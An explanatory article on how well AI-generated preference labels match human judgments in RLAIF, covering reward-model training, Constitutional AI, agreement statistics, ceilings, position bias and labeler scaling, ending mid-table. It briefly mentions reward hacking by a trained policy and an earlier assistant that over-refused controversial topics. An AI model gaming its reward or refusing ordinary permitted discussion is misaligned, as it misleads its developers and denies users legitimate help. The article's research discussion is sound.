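# How Well AI Preference Labels Based on Written Principles Match Human Judgments as the Labeling Model Grows

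## Background: comparison labels, reward models and written principles

The language models behind chat assistants are trained in several stages, and one of the later stages depends on judgments about which responses are better. A comparison label records which of two responses to the same prompt a judge preferred. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these labels and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any response. They then train the first model, the policy, to write responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the labels, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a language model, the labeler, supplies them.

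A labeler needs some indication of what "better" means. Developers can supply a principle, which is a sentence or short passage stating the standard for the choice. A list of such principles is called a constitution. One reason to have an AI apply the principles is that its labels are cheaper. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the 2026 price of a human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and the price of an AI comparison at less than a cent. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) adds that anyone can read a page of principles, but nobody can read tens of thousands of human labels and work out what standard they jointly set for a model. These advantages don't show whether the AI's labels resemble the ones people would have given, which has to be measured.

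### How a reward model learns from comparisons

RLHF usually begins with a model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good responses, called the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) baseline. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, give two reasons for training the model further. Qualities such as tone or harmlessness often have no single correct response to imitate, and people find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one. The survey's running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source, since political positions change. The user preferred the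 longer answer. The label records only that preference, not the reason for it or how much better the answer was.

Getting scores out of such records takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score r and makes the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depend only on the difference between their scores. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns that difference into a probability: equal scores give 50%, and a large lead gives a figure near 100%. Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means making this quantity small for every pair:

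loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) presents this as the standard method and notes that the labels usually come from human annotators, a prompted language model, or both. The formula is the same in each case. The reward model is normally a language model too. Developers take a pretrained one and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs a single number at the end of the response.

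Suppose that early in training the reward model scores the chosen response 0.4 and the rejected one 1.2. The difference is −0.8, the model's probability for the recorded choice is 0.31, and the loss is 1.17 (with natural logarithms). Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's. If the two scores swap, the difference becomes +0.8, the probability rises to 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.37. Widening the difference to 3 reduces the loss to about 0.05, so most of the change to the parameters comes from pairs that the reward model still ranks against the label.

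The loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons can therefore reveal only relative scores; a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. The loss also doesn't account for whether the label was right. If the reward model correctly scores one response 3 points higher but the labeler picked the other by mistake, the loss on that pair is about 3.05. Training on that pair pushes the scores strongly in the wrong direction, and only the other labels can counteract this.

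### How the policy learns from the reward

The policy starts as a copy of the SFT baseline. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make higher-scoring responses more probable. Developers most often use Proximal Policy Optimization. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm that assigns the whole reward at the last token of the response and compares it with a separate estimate of the expected reward.

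Maximizing the score without restraint tends to go wrong, because the reward model only approximates the judgments behind it. A policy can drift towards text that scores well and reads badly, a failure known as reward hacking. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the SFT baseline. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In the version that Lee and colleagues used, the policy maximizes the average of

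(1 − β) × reward − β × divergence

with β set to 0.05. To take invented figures, a policy with an average reward of 2.0 and a divergence of 10 comes to 1.9 − 0.5 = 1.4. A policy with a lower reward of 1.8 but a divergence of only 4 comes to 1.71 − 0.2 = 1.51, and the training favors it.

Even in RLHF, no person judges anything during this stage. Bai and colleagues defend their method by noting that the reward signal in ordinary RLHF already comes from an AI system, the reward model, and that people influence it only through the labels used to train that model. In RLAIF, an AI system produces labels as well.

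### Constitutional AI: a principle drawn at random for each pair

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the method in December 2022. Its researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels that identified harmful outputs. They also wanted to fix a problem from their earlier work, in which crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful questions and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss anything controversial. Correcting this with human feedback would have required collecting new labels, while a written principle is quick to change.

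The method has two stages, and only the second produces comparison labels. In the supervised stage, a model that had been trained with RLHF to be helpful, but not to be harmless, answered prompts designed to provoke bad behavior. It then went through four rounds of criticizing its answer against a principle and rewriting it. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. In the reinforcement learning stage, this fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and a labeling model compared them in place of a crowdworker.

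In the basic version, the labeler was a pretrained language model that had not been trained with RLHF. Its prompt began with a few solved examples, followed by a multiple-choice question in the same format. The question contained the conversation so far, one principle, the two responses marked (A) and (B), and the opening words of an answer for the model to complete. The researchers had written 16 principles for this purpose, separate from the critique instructions of the supervised stage, and drew one at random for each comparison. To produce the principle-conditioned label, they took the probability the labeler gave each option and rescaled the two probabilities to add up to one.

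In one prompt from the paper, a user wants help breaking into a neighbor's wifi. The responses and numbers here are invented. Response (A) simply refuses. Response (B) also refuses, but explains that breaking in would invade the neighbor's privacy and suggests asking for a guest password. The randomly drawn principle begins "Which of these assistant responses exhibits less harmful and more acceptable behavior?" The labeler assigns probability 0.12 to "(A)" and 0.28 to "(B)", with the remaining 0.60 spread over continuations that do not answer the question. Dividing the first two probabilities by their sum, 0.40, gives the label, which is 0.30 for (A) and 0.70 for (B). The reward model trains on these values directly. Its pairwise loss is weighted 70% with (B) as the chosen response and 30% with (A), so the loss is lowest when (B) scores about 0.85 higher than (A).

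Drawing a different principle could have produced a different label for the same pair. The 16 principles overlap a good deal, but they differ. Under several, the labeler simply picks the less harmful response. One is specifically about toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias, another is about what would suit a family audience, and a few are against preachy or accusatory responses, which might count against (B) if its explanation ran on. One favors the most thoughtful, respectful and cordial answer and does not mention harm. Bai and colleagues say they chose the list in an ad hoc way for research purposes. Each pair was labeled under only one principle, so any averaging over the list happened inside the reward model. The researchers found that this model behaved more robustly than one trained with a single principle throughout, though they judged this by inspection and did not measure it.

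They also tried chain of thought, in which the labeler writes out its reasoning before choosing. For this they used the helpful RLHF model as the labeler, which wrote better reasoning than the pretrained model. The written reasoning usually committed the labeler to one option, so its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the researchers clamped them to between 40% and 60% before training on them.

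People labeled about 43% of the comparisons used to train the reward model. These were the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. The AI labeler supplied the 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, one for each harmful prompt. People had written 42,496 of those prompts, and a language model had generated the other 140,335. The researchers could have mixed human and AI labels for both qualities, but they kept human labels out of harmlessness to show that the technique worked there. The resulting assistant still depended on human labels as well as the constitution. Human labels also shaped the helpful model that wrote the first answers and revisions, and that later served as the labeler in the chain-of-thought version.

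### One fixed instruction per task

A hybrid reward model cannot show how well AI labels would do by themselves. Lee and colleagues, at Google, made this criticism of the Anthropic work and designed experiments to test human and AI labels separately. They took existing datasets of human comparisons for three tasks, which were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a dialogue, and giving harmless ones. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels that PaLM 2, Google's own language model, gave to comparisons from the same dataset.

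Their labeler worked much like Anthropic's. It read a text and two candidate responses, and the researchers turned its probabilities for the answers "1" and "2" into a label. But they used the same instruction for every pair within a task, rather than drawing a principle from a constitution. For helpfulness, the instruction told the labeler it was an expert rater and asked it to choose the most helpful and honest response. For harmlessness, it asked which response was more harmful, and the researchers treated the other as preferred. The summarization instruction had a short form, which asked only which summary was better, and a long form, which defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality in detail, much as a guide for human annotators would.

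Both papers count as RLAIF, but their results do not measure quite the same thing. A fixed instruction can follow the one that human annotators received, as the long summarization instruction did in style. When the labeler and the annotator then disagree, the likely causes are labeler error and noise in the human judgment. With a sampled principle, the labeler may also have applied its principle correctly while the person answered a different question. For example, the principle may concern which answer is more cordial, when Anthropic asked the annotator to pick the more harmful one. When the labeler is asked only which response is better, with no written criterion, it relies on whatever notion of quality it learned in training. An agreement figure from one of these setups therefore can't be assumed to apply to another.

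Later descriptions tend to leave unclear how many principles the labeler saw for each comparison. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), for instance, describes Constitutional AI as a model comparing two samples under a written list of principles, which could suggest that the labeler saw the whole list at once. The same paper describes a newer alternative to random sampling, in which researchers select for each pair the principles on which the two responses differ most. This would avoid comparing responses under an irrelevant principle, such as judging two answers about wifi by a principle about sexism. Lambert reports that labelers now commonly explain their reasoning before they choose, and that since late 2024 developers have increasingly used rubrics (lists of criteria written for a particular prompt) to reward responses during reinforcement learning.

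Anthropic has moved somewhat away from its 2022 list. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company published a new constitution in January 2026 as part of a shift away from training its model to follow a simple list. Claude still ranks possible responses, and this is one of several kinds of training data it constructs using the new document, according to the company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*. The labeler now works from a long text about character and values, which makes it much less obvious what a matching human label would be.

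Whatever the written standard, replacing the human judge with an AI raises three questions. Do the AI labels match the ones people give to the same pairs? Does the match improve as the labeler grows, and if so, does it level off? Does a closer match produce a better policy? The first two answers don't settle the third, because the policy is trained against a reward model fitted to all the labels, rather than on the labels directly. Fitting the reward model can partly average out scattered mistakes, but not consistent ones. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. If that is right, two sets of labels that agree with human judgments at the same rate could train quite different policies.

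## How agreement is measured and how high it can go

Agreement is the share of comparisons on which the AI label matches the human one. Lee and colleagues compute it in two steps. They first turn the labeler's probabilities into a plain choice, so a label of 0.6 for the first response and 0.4 for the second becomes a vote for the first. They then average the matches over all D pairs in the dataset:

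agreement = (1/D) × Σ 1[AI choice on pair i = human choice on pair i]

The bracketed term equals 1 when the two choices match and 0 when they differ. Five invented pairs show the calculation:

| Pair | Labeler's probability for the first response | Labeler's choice | Human's choice | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | first | first | 1 |
| 2 | 0.95 | first | first | 1 |
| 3 | 0.52 | first | second | 0 |
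| 4 | 0.10 | second | second | 1 |
| 5 | 0.03 | second | first | 0 |

Three matches out of five give an agreement of 60%. Pairs 3 and 5 lower the figure equally, although the labeler split its probability almost evenly in pair 3 and put nearly all of it on one response in pair 5. A reward model trained on these probabilities would learn very little from pair 3 and a great deal from pair 5, so two labelers with the same agreement can supply quite different training data.

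### Chance, ties and the choice of pairs

A labeler that flips a coin agrees with anyone on about half the pairs, so 50% is the floor. Cohen's kappa is a common statistic that discounts the matches expected by chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

The chance term depends on how often each judge picks each option. In the table, the labeler and the human each picked the first response three times out of five, so chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 and kappa is 0.17. If researchers shuffle the order of the two responses, human choices split about evenly between first and second place. Chance agreement is then 50%, even for a labeler that always picks the first response. Kappa becomes twice the agreement rate minus one, so it adds no information beyond the agreement rate. For example, 78% agreement gives a kappa of 0.56.

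How ties are handled makes more difference. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected the Reddit summary comparisons that Lee and colleagues later reused. Their labelers rated each pair on a nine-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was. To measure agreement, the researchers dropped every comparison on which either judge was indifferent.

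In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 32 trained annotators to compare responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, with "neutral" as an equally valid answer, and kept these ties when measuring agreement. The annotators chose neutral on 43.9% of the harmlessness comparisons and 31.1% of the helpfulness ones. Four language models, each given one fixed instruction per task, chose it at most 4% of the time. On average, the models agreed with individual annotators on 45.2% of harmlessness comparisons and 49.6% of helpfulness comparisons, while random picks among the three answers would agree on 33.3%. Because the models rarely chose neutral, nearly all of their matches must have been on pairs where the annotator had a preference. Dropping the pairs that the annotator called neutral would therefore raise the same models' agreement to roughly 80% for harmlessness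 and 70% for helpfulness.

When people must choose between two responses, the dataset doesn't show which pairs they considered ties. If they have no preference on 43.9% of pairs, their choices on those pairs are random, and even a flawless labeler can match only about 78% of all the labels. Lee and colleagues ran into this problem when they evaluated their finished policies. Many of the harmlessness responses were equally safe, so they had people rate each one separately as harmful or harmless instead of ranking them.

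The agreement rate also depends on which pairs researchers choose. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds easy pairs by prompting a model for one good response and one bad one. Two responses sampled from the same model with the same prompt are usually much closer in quality, so any two judges will agree on them less often.

### The agreement ceiling

Some human labels are mistaken, and a labeler that makes no mistakes will disagree with every one of those. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that even a human would not score perfectly against the majority of other humans, and that a score is hard to interpret without knowing the highest achievable score.

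A simple model gives an estimate. Suppose each pair has a right answer, the human label is right with probability h, the labeler is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. The two labels match when both are right, which has probability ah. They also match when both are wrong, because with only two options there is only one wrong answer to give. Adding the two cases gives

agreement = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

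If h = 0.85, two humans agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of pairs. A perfect labeler (a = 1) agrees with a human on 85%, which is the agreement ceiling. If a real labeler scores 78%, solving 0.78 = 0.15 + 0.70a gives a = 0.90. This labeler is more accurate than the humans, at 90% versus 85%, even though it disagrees with their labels on 22% of pairs. Human mistakes account for 13.5 points of that disagreement and labeler mistakes for 8.5.

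Nobody can observe h directly, but the rate H at which two people agree implies a value for it: h = (1 + √(2H − 1)) / 2. In the training data for Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, labelers agreed with each other, and with the researchers, on 72% of comparisons, which implies h = 0.83. At that value, the majority vote of three labelers should be right 92% of the time and match a researcher on 78% of pairs. The researchers observed a 77% match.

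Another of their results fits less well. On summaries from one small language model, labelers agreed with each other 68.6% of the time, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Under the model behind h, the last figure should lie between the other two. The 73% figure has a standard error of 4 points, and the three figures may come from different mixes of people and pairs, so this result doesn't refute the model, but it does mean that any value of h worked out this way is rough.

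The assumption of independent mistakes matters more. If the labeler tends to go wrong on the same pairs as people do, agreement rises without any gain in accuracy. With independent mistakes, a labeler that is right on 80% of pairs should repeat 20% of the human mistakes in the example and agree with the humans 71% of the time. If it repeats 43% of their mistakes instead, agreement rises to 78%, and the formula gives an accuracy of 90% rather than the true 80%. A labeler that made exactly the same mistakes as the human would reach 100% agreement, well above the supposed ceiling. Human raters can also share mistakes with each other, which makes the calculation overstate h.

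Length could plausibly cause such shared mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve existing summaries with small edits, then asked other people to choose between the original and edited versions. The judges preferred the edited summary 88.6% of the time when the edit made it longer, but only 76.2% of the time when the edit made it shorter. The gap was wider for the larger of two reward models trained on human labels, which preferred the longer edits 89.2% of the time and the shorter ones 66.0% of the time. If people and models both favor longer text, they will agree more often than we would expect from their accuracy alone. However, the gaps may also arise because additions are easier to get right than cuts.

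### Does 78% match human raters?

In Lee and colleagues' best summarization result, the labeler agreed with human judgments 78.0% of the time. It saw one fixed, detailed instruction and wrote out a chain of thought before choosing. Lee and colleagues concluded that the labeler does well in absolute terms, because Stiennon and colleagues had put human agreement on the same dataset at 73–77%. If the two figures described the same kind of pairs, the labeler would agree with people slightly more often than people agree with each other and, under the ceiling model, would be more accurate than a single human rater.

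The AI and human agreement figures are based on different kinds of pairs. Lee and colleagues tested the AI labeler only on comparisons that the human had marked 1, 2, 8 or 9 on the nine-point scale, the ratings that show a confident preference. The human figures, 77% between labelers and researchers and 73% among researchers, leave out only the indifferent answers, so they include many close calls that the AI labeler was not tested on.

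Stiennon and colleagues also supply a fairer benchmark. For each labeler, they worked out a confidence threshold above which they expected that person's labels to match the researchers' own 80% of the time. The thresholds varied from person to person, and the 80% was a target used to set them, so it is only an approximate guide to human agreement on confident pairs. The AI labeler's 78% falls just below it. If two humans agree on 80% of such pairs, the ceiling model gives a human accuracy of h = 0.89 and an AI accuracy of a = 0.86. The 78% is also the best result from eleven prompts tested on the same pairs, which inflates it slightly. It is a good score, but not a reason to rank the AI labeler above human raters.

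### Harder pairs

How often people agree with each other varies widely with the pairs they compare. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same policy after reinforcement learning. They agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest, between a summary from the SFT baseline and one written by a person. Under the ceiling model, these rates correspond to ceilings of 77% and 89%, so a labeler that scores 75% is close to its limit on the hardest pairs but about 14 points below it on the easiest.

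When the researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Much of the disagreement without discussion may therefore come from one judge noticing something the other missed, although discussion also gives people a reason to conform.

Pairs of outputs can become harder to judge as the model that produces them improves. Labelers agreed with each other on 70.8% of comparisons between summaries from a supervised model, but on only 60.4% (standard error 5.9 points) when the summaries came from a model of the same size that had been improved with reinforcement learning. The larger reward model's agreement with labelers also fell, from 69.7% to 62.3%. A developer who tracks agreement on fresh samples from an improving policy could therefore see agreement fall even though the labeler has not changed.

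Lin and colleagues looked for the same effect in an AI labeler. They gave LLaMA-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, 500 summary pairs at each of the human confidence scores 2, 4, 6 and 8, using one fixed prompt. It agreed with the human labels less often at lower scores, and they concluded that difficult pairs produce noisier AI labels. That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on treating a higher score as greater certainty across the whole scale, as Lin and colleagues do. On the scale as Stiennon and colleagues describe it, and as Lee and colleagues used it, 2 and 8 both mark confident choices, for opposite summaries, while 4 and 6 both mark doubtful ones. On that reading, a steady rise in agreement from 2 to 8 would need another explanation, such as a labeler that favors the summary shown in one position. The human figures are therefore better evidence that difficulty lowers agreement.

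### Sampling error and paired comparisons

An agreement figure also has sampling error because it is measured on a limited number of pairs. With n independent pairs and agreement p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Bai and colleagues tested labelers on 438 comparison questions. At 85% agreement, a test of that size has a standard error of about 1.7 points and a 95% interval of roughly 82% to 88%. Lee and colleagues used 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task. At 78% agreement, a test with 3,500 pairs has a standard error of about 0.7 points and a 95% interval of 76.6% to 79.4%.

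These formulas apply to a single figure. Comparing two prompts or two labelers on the same pairs requires a different calculation, because both are scored on the same easy pairs and against the same mistaken human labels. They give the same answer on most pairs, and those pairs provide no evidence about which is better. Where their answers differ, exactly one matches the human label. A paired test, such as McNemar's, uses only the pairs where they differ to check whether one matches the human label more often than chance would explain.

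For summarization, Lee and colleagues' plainest prompt, which contained no written criterion, scored 76.1%, 1.9 points below the best one. Treating the two results as separate samples of 3,500 pairs gives the difference a standard error of 1.0 point, which leaves it just short of conventional significance. But if both prompts labeled the same pairs, the standard error depends on how many pairs they answered differently, which the two percentages don't show. Suppose they differed on 350 pairs. The better prompt must then have matched the human label on about 208 of them and the plainer one on 142, so the standard error would be 0.5 points and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If they differed on 1,050 pairs, the split would be about 558 to 492, and the evidence would be borderline again.

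### One person's label or the majority's

In the ceiling model, every label that differs from the right answer counts as a mistake. But on questions of taste, two people can disagree without either being wrong, so the measured agreement can depend on whose label the AI has to match.

The same labeler gets a higher agreement score when it is compared with a majority vote instead of one person. If each person is right 85% of the time (h = 0.85) and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three people is right 93.9% of the time. A labeler that is right 90% of the time (a = 0.90) matches a single person on 78% of pairs but matches this majority on 85%, so the two kinds of agreement figures are not directly comparable.

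He and colleagues had three annotators judge each of their 1,400 conversations. Where a majority existed, an individual annotator agreed with it 79.8% of the time on harmlessness and 76.7% on helpfulness. These rates are inflated by the annotator's own vote, since a majority in a two-to-one split automatically matches two of the three voters. For pairs with a majority, the rates imply that about 61% of harmlessness votes and 70% of helpfulness votes split this way, and that two annotators agreed with each other only about 60% of the time on harmlessness and 53% on helpfulness. Including pairs with three different answers would lower both agreement rates further. The AI judges' 49.6% on helpfulness is therefore close to what a second person would achieve, but their 45.2% on harmlessness is well short.

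Agreement with the model varies widely from one annotator to another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched one annotator on 18.3% of harmlessness pairs and another on 63.3%. Each figure is based on 60 pairs, so the sampling error is about 6 points, too small to explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from how readily a person answers "neutral", a habit that carried over between tasks among the ten annotators who did both. People who often disagreed with the majority of the other annotators were also harder to predict.

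When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was shown eight of a person's earlier judgments, with the person's spoken explanation of each, its agreement with that person rose from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness. But averaged over all the models and kinds of example that He and colleagues tried, this personalization did not do significantly better than always guessing each person's most frequent answer.

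### Testing whether an AI can replace an annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer to whether an AI can replace a human annotator. An agreement percentage alone is not enough to decide this. The procedure needs at least three people who label the same 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the AI match the remaining people. Suppose Ana and Ben prefer response A, Carla prefers B, and the AI picks A. With Carla left out, the AI matches both remaining people and Carla matches neither, so the AI does better on this item. With Ana left out, she and the AI both match Ben but not Carla, and the tie counts in favor of each. The results over all items give the share on which the AI does at least as well as the person left out, and the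 share on which the person does at least as well as the AI.

A paired t-test then checks whether the AI's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin, which allows for the lower cost of AI labels. The procedure repeats this test for each annotator and corrects for running several tests. The AI passes if the result is significant for at least half of the annotators. Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed with some prompt on nine of the datasets.

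The margin can decide the result. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) applies the test, with a margin of 0.15, to Gemini 3 Flash, which compared 50 pairs of written descriptions under the same protocol as three graduate students. The AI's average share was 0.897 and the students' was 0.885, and the AI won against all three. Because ties count for both sides, those shares mean that the AI and a typical student tied on all but about 11 of the 50 items and split those almost equally. Without the margin, a difference that small would be far from significant. The result supports the claim that the AI is not much worse than a student, but not the stronger claim that it is as good.

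The procedure also requires each person to label many items, but preference data often come from large crowds. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators rated ten pairs each. That was too few to usefully test the AI against any one annotator, so the researchers used the AI's average share instead.

Omar and colleagues designed their test for this situation. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and at least three human labels for each, then replaces one of those labels with the AI's. It compares agreement in the mixed panel with agreement in the all-human panel, using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles more than two judges. By default, the AI may increase disagreement by no more than 10%. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.50, for example, the mixed panel must stay reliably above 0.45. About 100 items are often enough.

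The test covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard chain-of-thought prompt, the AI passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35.3%. Choosing the best of five prompting methods for each combination raised this to 47.3%. Whether the AI passed depended mainly on the task, so neither rate can replace a test on the comparisons a developer wants to label. A pass also doesn't show that the labels are right, because an AI that shares the annotators' mistakes will pass more easily. An AI that matches the annotators as a whole can still misrepresent a smaller group of them.

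Both tests need several human labels per item, which training datasets rarely have. Stiennon and colleagues gave most comparisons to a single labeler to cover as many different pairs as possible. Anyone who wants to test an AI labeler on such data must first collect extra human labels, but only for a hundred or so pairs.

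## Agreement as the labeler grows

Before training any model on AI labels, Bai and colleagues tested whether language models could identify the better of two responses, and whether larger models did so more often. Other researchers have since run similar tests with other models and tasks. Larger labelers usually match the human labels more often, but the tests use different kinds of human label, and none clearly uses a principle drawn at random from a constitution.

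### Comparisons written by researchers

Bai and colleagues' test had 438 pairs of responses, each ending a conversation. Anthropic researchers wrote the pairs and ranked them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so the reference labels came from a few specialists rather than crowdworkers. The first 221 pairs dated from earlier work. By 2022, models agreed with the researchers on well over 90% of those, so the pairs could barely distinguish one labeler from another. The researchers therefore added 217 harder pairs, most of them subtle tests of harmlessness. In some, the worse response was harmless but evasive and unhelpful.

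The labelers had up to 52 billion parameters. Some were only pretrained, and others had also been through RLHF for helpfulness. They answered each pair as a multiple-choice question in the format that Constitutional AI uses for labeling. That format includes a principle, but the paper does not specify which one was used here. A reasonable guess is one of the two principles, out of 16, about choosing the most helpful, honest and harmless response, since the researchers ranked responses by those qualities.

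Bai and colleagues used reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels for comparison. A reward model got a pair right if it gave the better response the higher score. The paper plots the results against model size but does not list the values. Larger labelers agreed with the researchers more often, and writing out a chain of thought helped the larger ones significantly. Bai and colleagues forecast from this trend that labelers above 52 billion parameters would be competitive with the human-trained reward model. The 52-billion-parameter labeler's probabilities were also reasonably well calibrated on these questions, so an option it gave about 70% was right roughly 70% of the time. Calibration matters because the reward model trained on its labels learns from these probabilities.

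The combined score understates some of the growth. Models had nearly solved the older half of the pairs, so most further improvement had to come from the newer half. If a hypothetical labeler agrees on 92% of the older pairs and 78% of the newer ones, it agrees on 85% of all 438. If it then improves by four points on the newer pairs alone, its combined score rises by only two.

The human-trained reward model may also have been a weak baseline. Bai and colleagues suspect that it learned the crowdworkers' preference for evasive answers, and some of the harder pairs penalize such answers. A labeler could overtake this reward model on the test without being any better at judging ordinary responses.

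A second test did use crowdworkers' labels, on 254 conversations in which a crowdworker had tried to provoke a model into bad behavior. The researchers kept only conversations to which this crowdworker and an independent reviewer had given the same extreme rating on a five-point harmfulness scale. The labeler read one conversation at a time and answered the same question about each, whether the assistant had behaved harmfully or ethically. Bai and colleagues concluded from their tests that models identify harm significantly better as they become more capable. They suggest that small models may have struggled because the human side of these conversations was usually harmful, whatever the assistant did. Because two people agreed on each rating, few of the labels should be wrong, and a perfect labeler should score close to 100%. The test excludes close calls, so it measures only whether a labeler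 recognizes clear harm.

### Three sizes of PaLM 2

Lee and colleagues measured how often three sizes of PaLM 2 agreed with confident human labels on pairs of summaries, using the same detailed instruction with chain of thought for each model. Agreement was 62.7% for the extra-small model (XS), 73.8% for the small model (S) and 78.0% for the large model (L), the highest they reported for summarization. The paper gives no parameter counts, so these figures show that agreement rises with size but not how fast.

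The comparison may slightly favor the large model. Lee and colleagues chose this prompt because it worked best with PaLM 2 L, and a smaller model might do better with a different one. In particular, XS may not benefit from chain-of-thought reasoning, since Bai and colleagues saw significant gains from it only in larger models.

### Position bias

Part of the gap between the three models comes from position bias. Many labelers favor whichever summary comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of quality. Researchers detect this bias by asking about each pair twice and reversing the order the second time. A labeler that picks the same position both times has chosen a different summary each time, so one of the two choices must be wrong.

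When each pair was shown in both orders, PaLM 2 XS picked the same position both times on 56% of pairs, S on 21% and L on 18%. The direction of this bias also changed with size. When the models repeated a position, XS picked the second one 99% of the time and S 91%, while L picked the first one 94% of the time. Random choices would have split about evenly between the two positions.

To correct for position bias, Lee and colleagues averaged the labeler's probabilities over both orders. Suppose a labeler gives summary A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first, and gives summary B 0.6 when B comes first. It has picked the first summary both times. Its two probabilities for A are 0.9 and 0.4, which average to 0.65, so the final label favors A. Averaging largely cancels the preference for the first position and leaves the labeler's weaker preference between the summaries themselves.

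The published rates allow a rough estimate of what the bias costs. Assume that averaging recovers nothing, so that the final label on a same-position pair is no better than a coin flip. If s is the share of such pairs and c is the agreement on all the others, then

agreement = 0.5s + (1 − s)c

For XS, 0.627 = 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.44c, which gives c = 0.79. The table's last column repeats the calculation assuming that 60% of the same-position labels match the human label, instead of 50%.

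| Labeler | Agreement | Same position after swap | Agreement on other pairs (coin flips) | Agreement on other pairs (60% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% | 79% | 66% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% | 80% | 77% |
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% | 84% | 82% |

If the same-position labels are random, the three models do almost equally well on the remaining pairs. XS would have reached about 74% overall if it had repeated positions as rarely as L, closing 11 points of its 15-point gap with L. The same change would raise S by only about one point, so the bias matters much less to the gap between S and L.

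This result depends heavily on the coin-flip assumption. Averaging recovered a preference in the example above, so it may do better than chance on the same-position labels. If it gets 60% of them right, XS's agreement on the other pairs drops to 66%, which would make XS a poor judge of content as well as a biased one.

The remaining pairs also differ from model to model. XS gave consistent answers on only 44% of pairs, probably the easier ones, while L gave consistent answers on 82%. L would probably beat XS by more than five points if both were scored on the same pairs. The bias may also come partly from weak judgment, because a labeler that can't tell two summaries apart still has to choose one and may choose by position. Removing the bias would leave it guessing on those pairs. Position bias plausibly accounts for much of XS's deficit, but these figures can't cleanly separate its effect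 from that of a weaker grasp of the summaries.

### Open models from 7 to 405 billion parameters

*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), from a different group than *PERSONAJUDGE*, made a larger comparison. It tested nine open models and GPT-4 on the tasks that Lee and colleagues had used, comparing the models' labels with the original human labels on about 1,000 pairs per task. The models received one fixed instruction for each task, which spelled out the criteria.

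The researchers collected labels in two ways. In the first, the labeler saw both responses and chose one. The researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the two agreement rates. In the second, the labeler saw one response at a time and scored it from 1 to 10, and the response with the better score counted as its choice. The second method rules out position bias because the two responses are never shown together.

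| Labeler | Single scores: summaries | Single scores: helpfulness | Single scores: harmlessness | Side by side: summaries | Side by side: helpfulness | Side by side: harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 67.3% | 72.1% | 61.9% | 65.7% | 66.4% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2 72B | 75.0% | 73.3% | 73.9% | 71.4% | 71.2% | 67.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.9% | 68.1% | 70.1% | 64.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 75.9% | 72.4% | 72.1% | 67.8% | 68.6% | 51.2% |
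| Gemma 2 9B | 74.9% | 70.7% | 72.7% | 67.4% | 66.7% | 67.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.8% | 72.4% | 74.4% | 68.5% | 67.4% | 68.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.2% | 70.2% | – | 61.0% | 66.0% | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7% | 73.1% | – | 58.1% | 69.8% | – |
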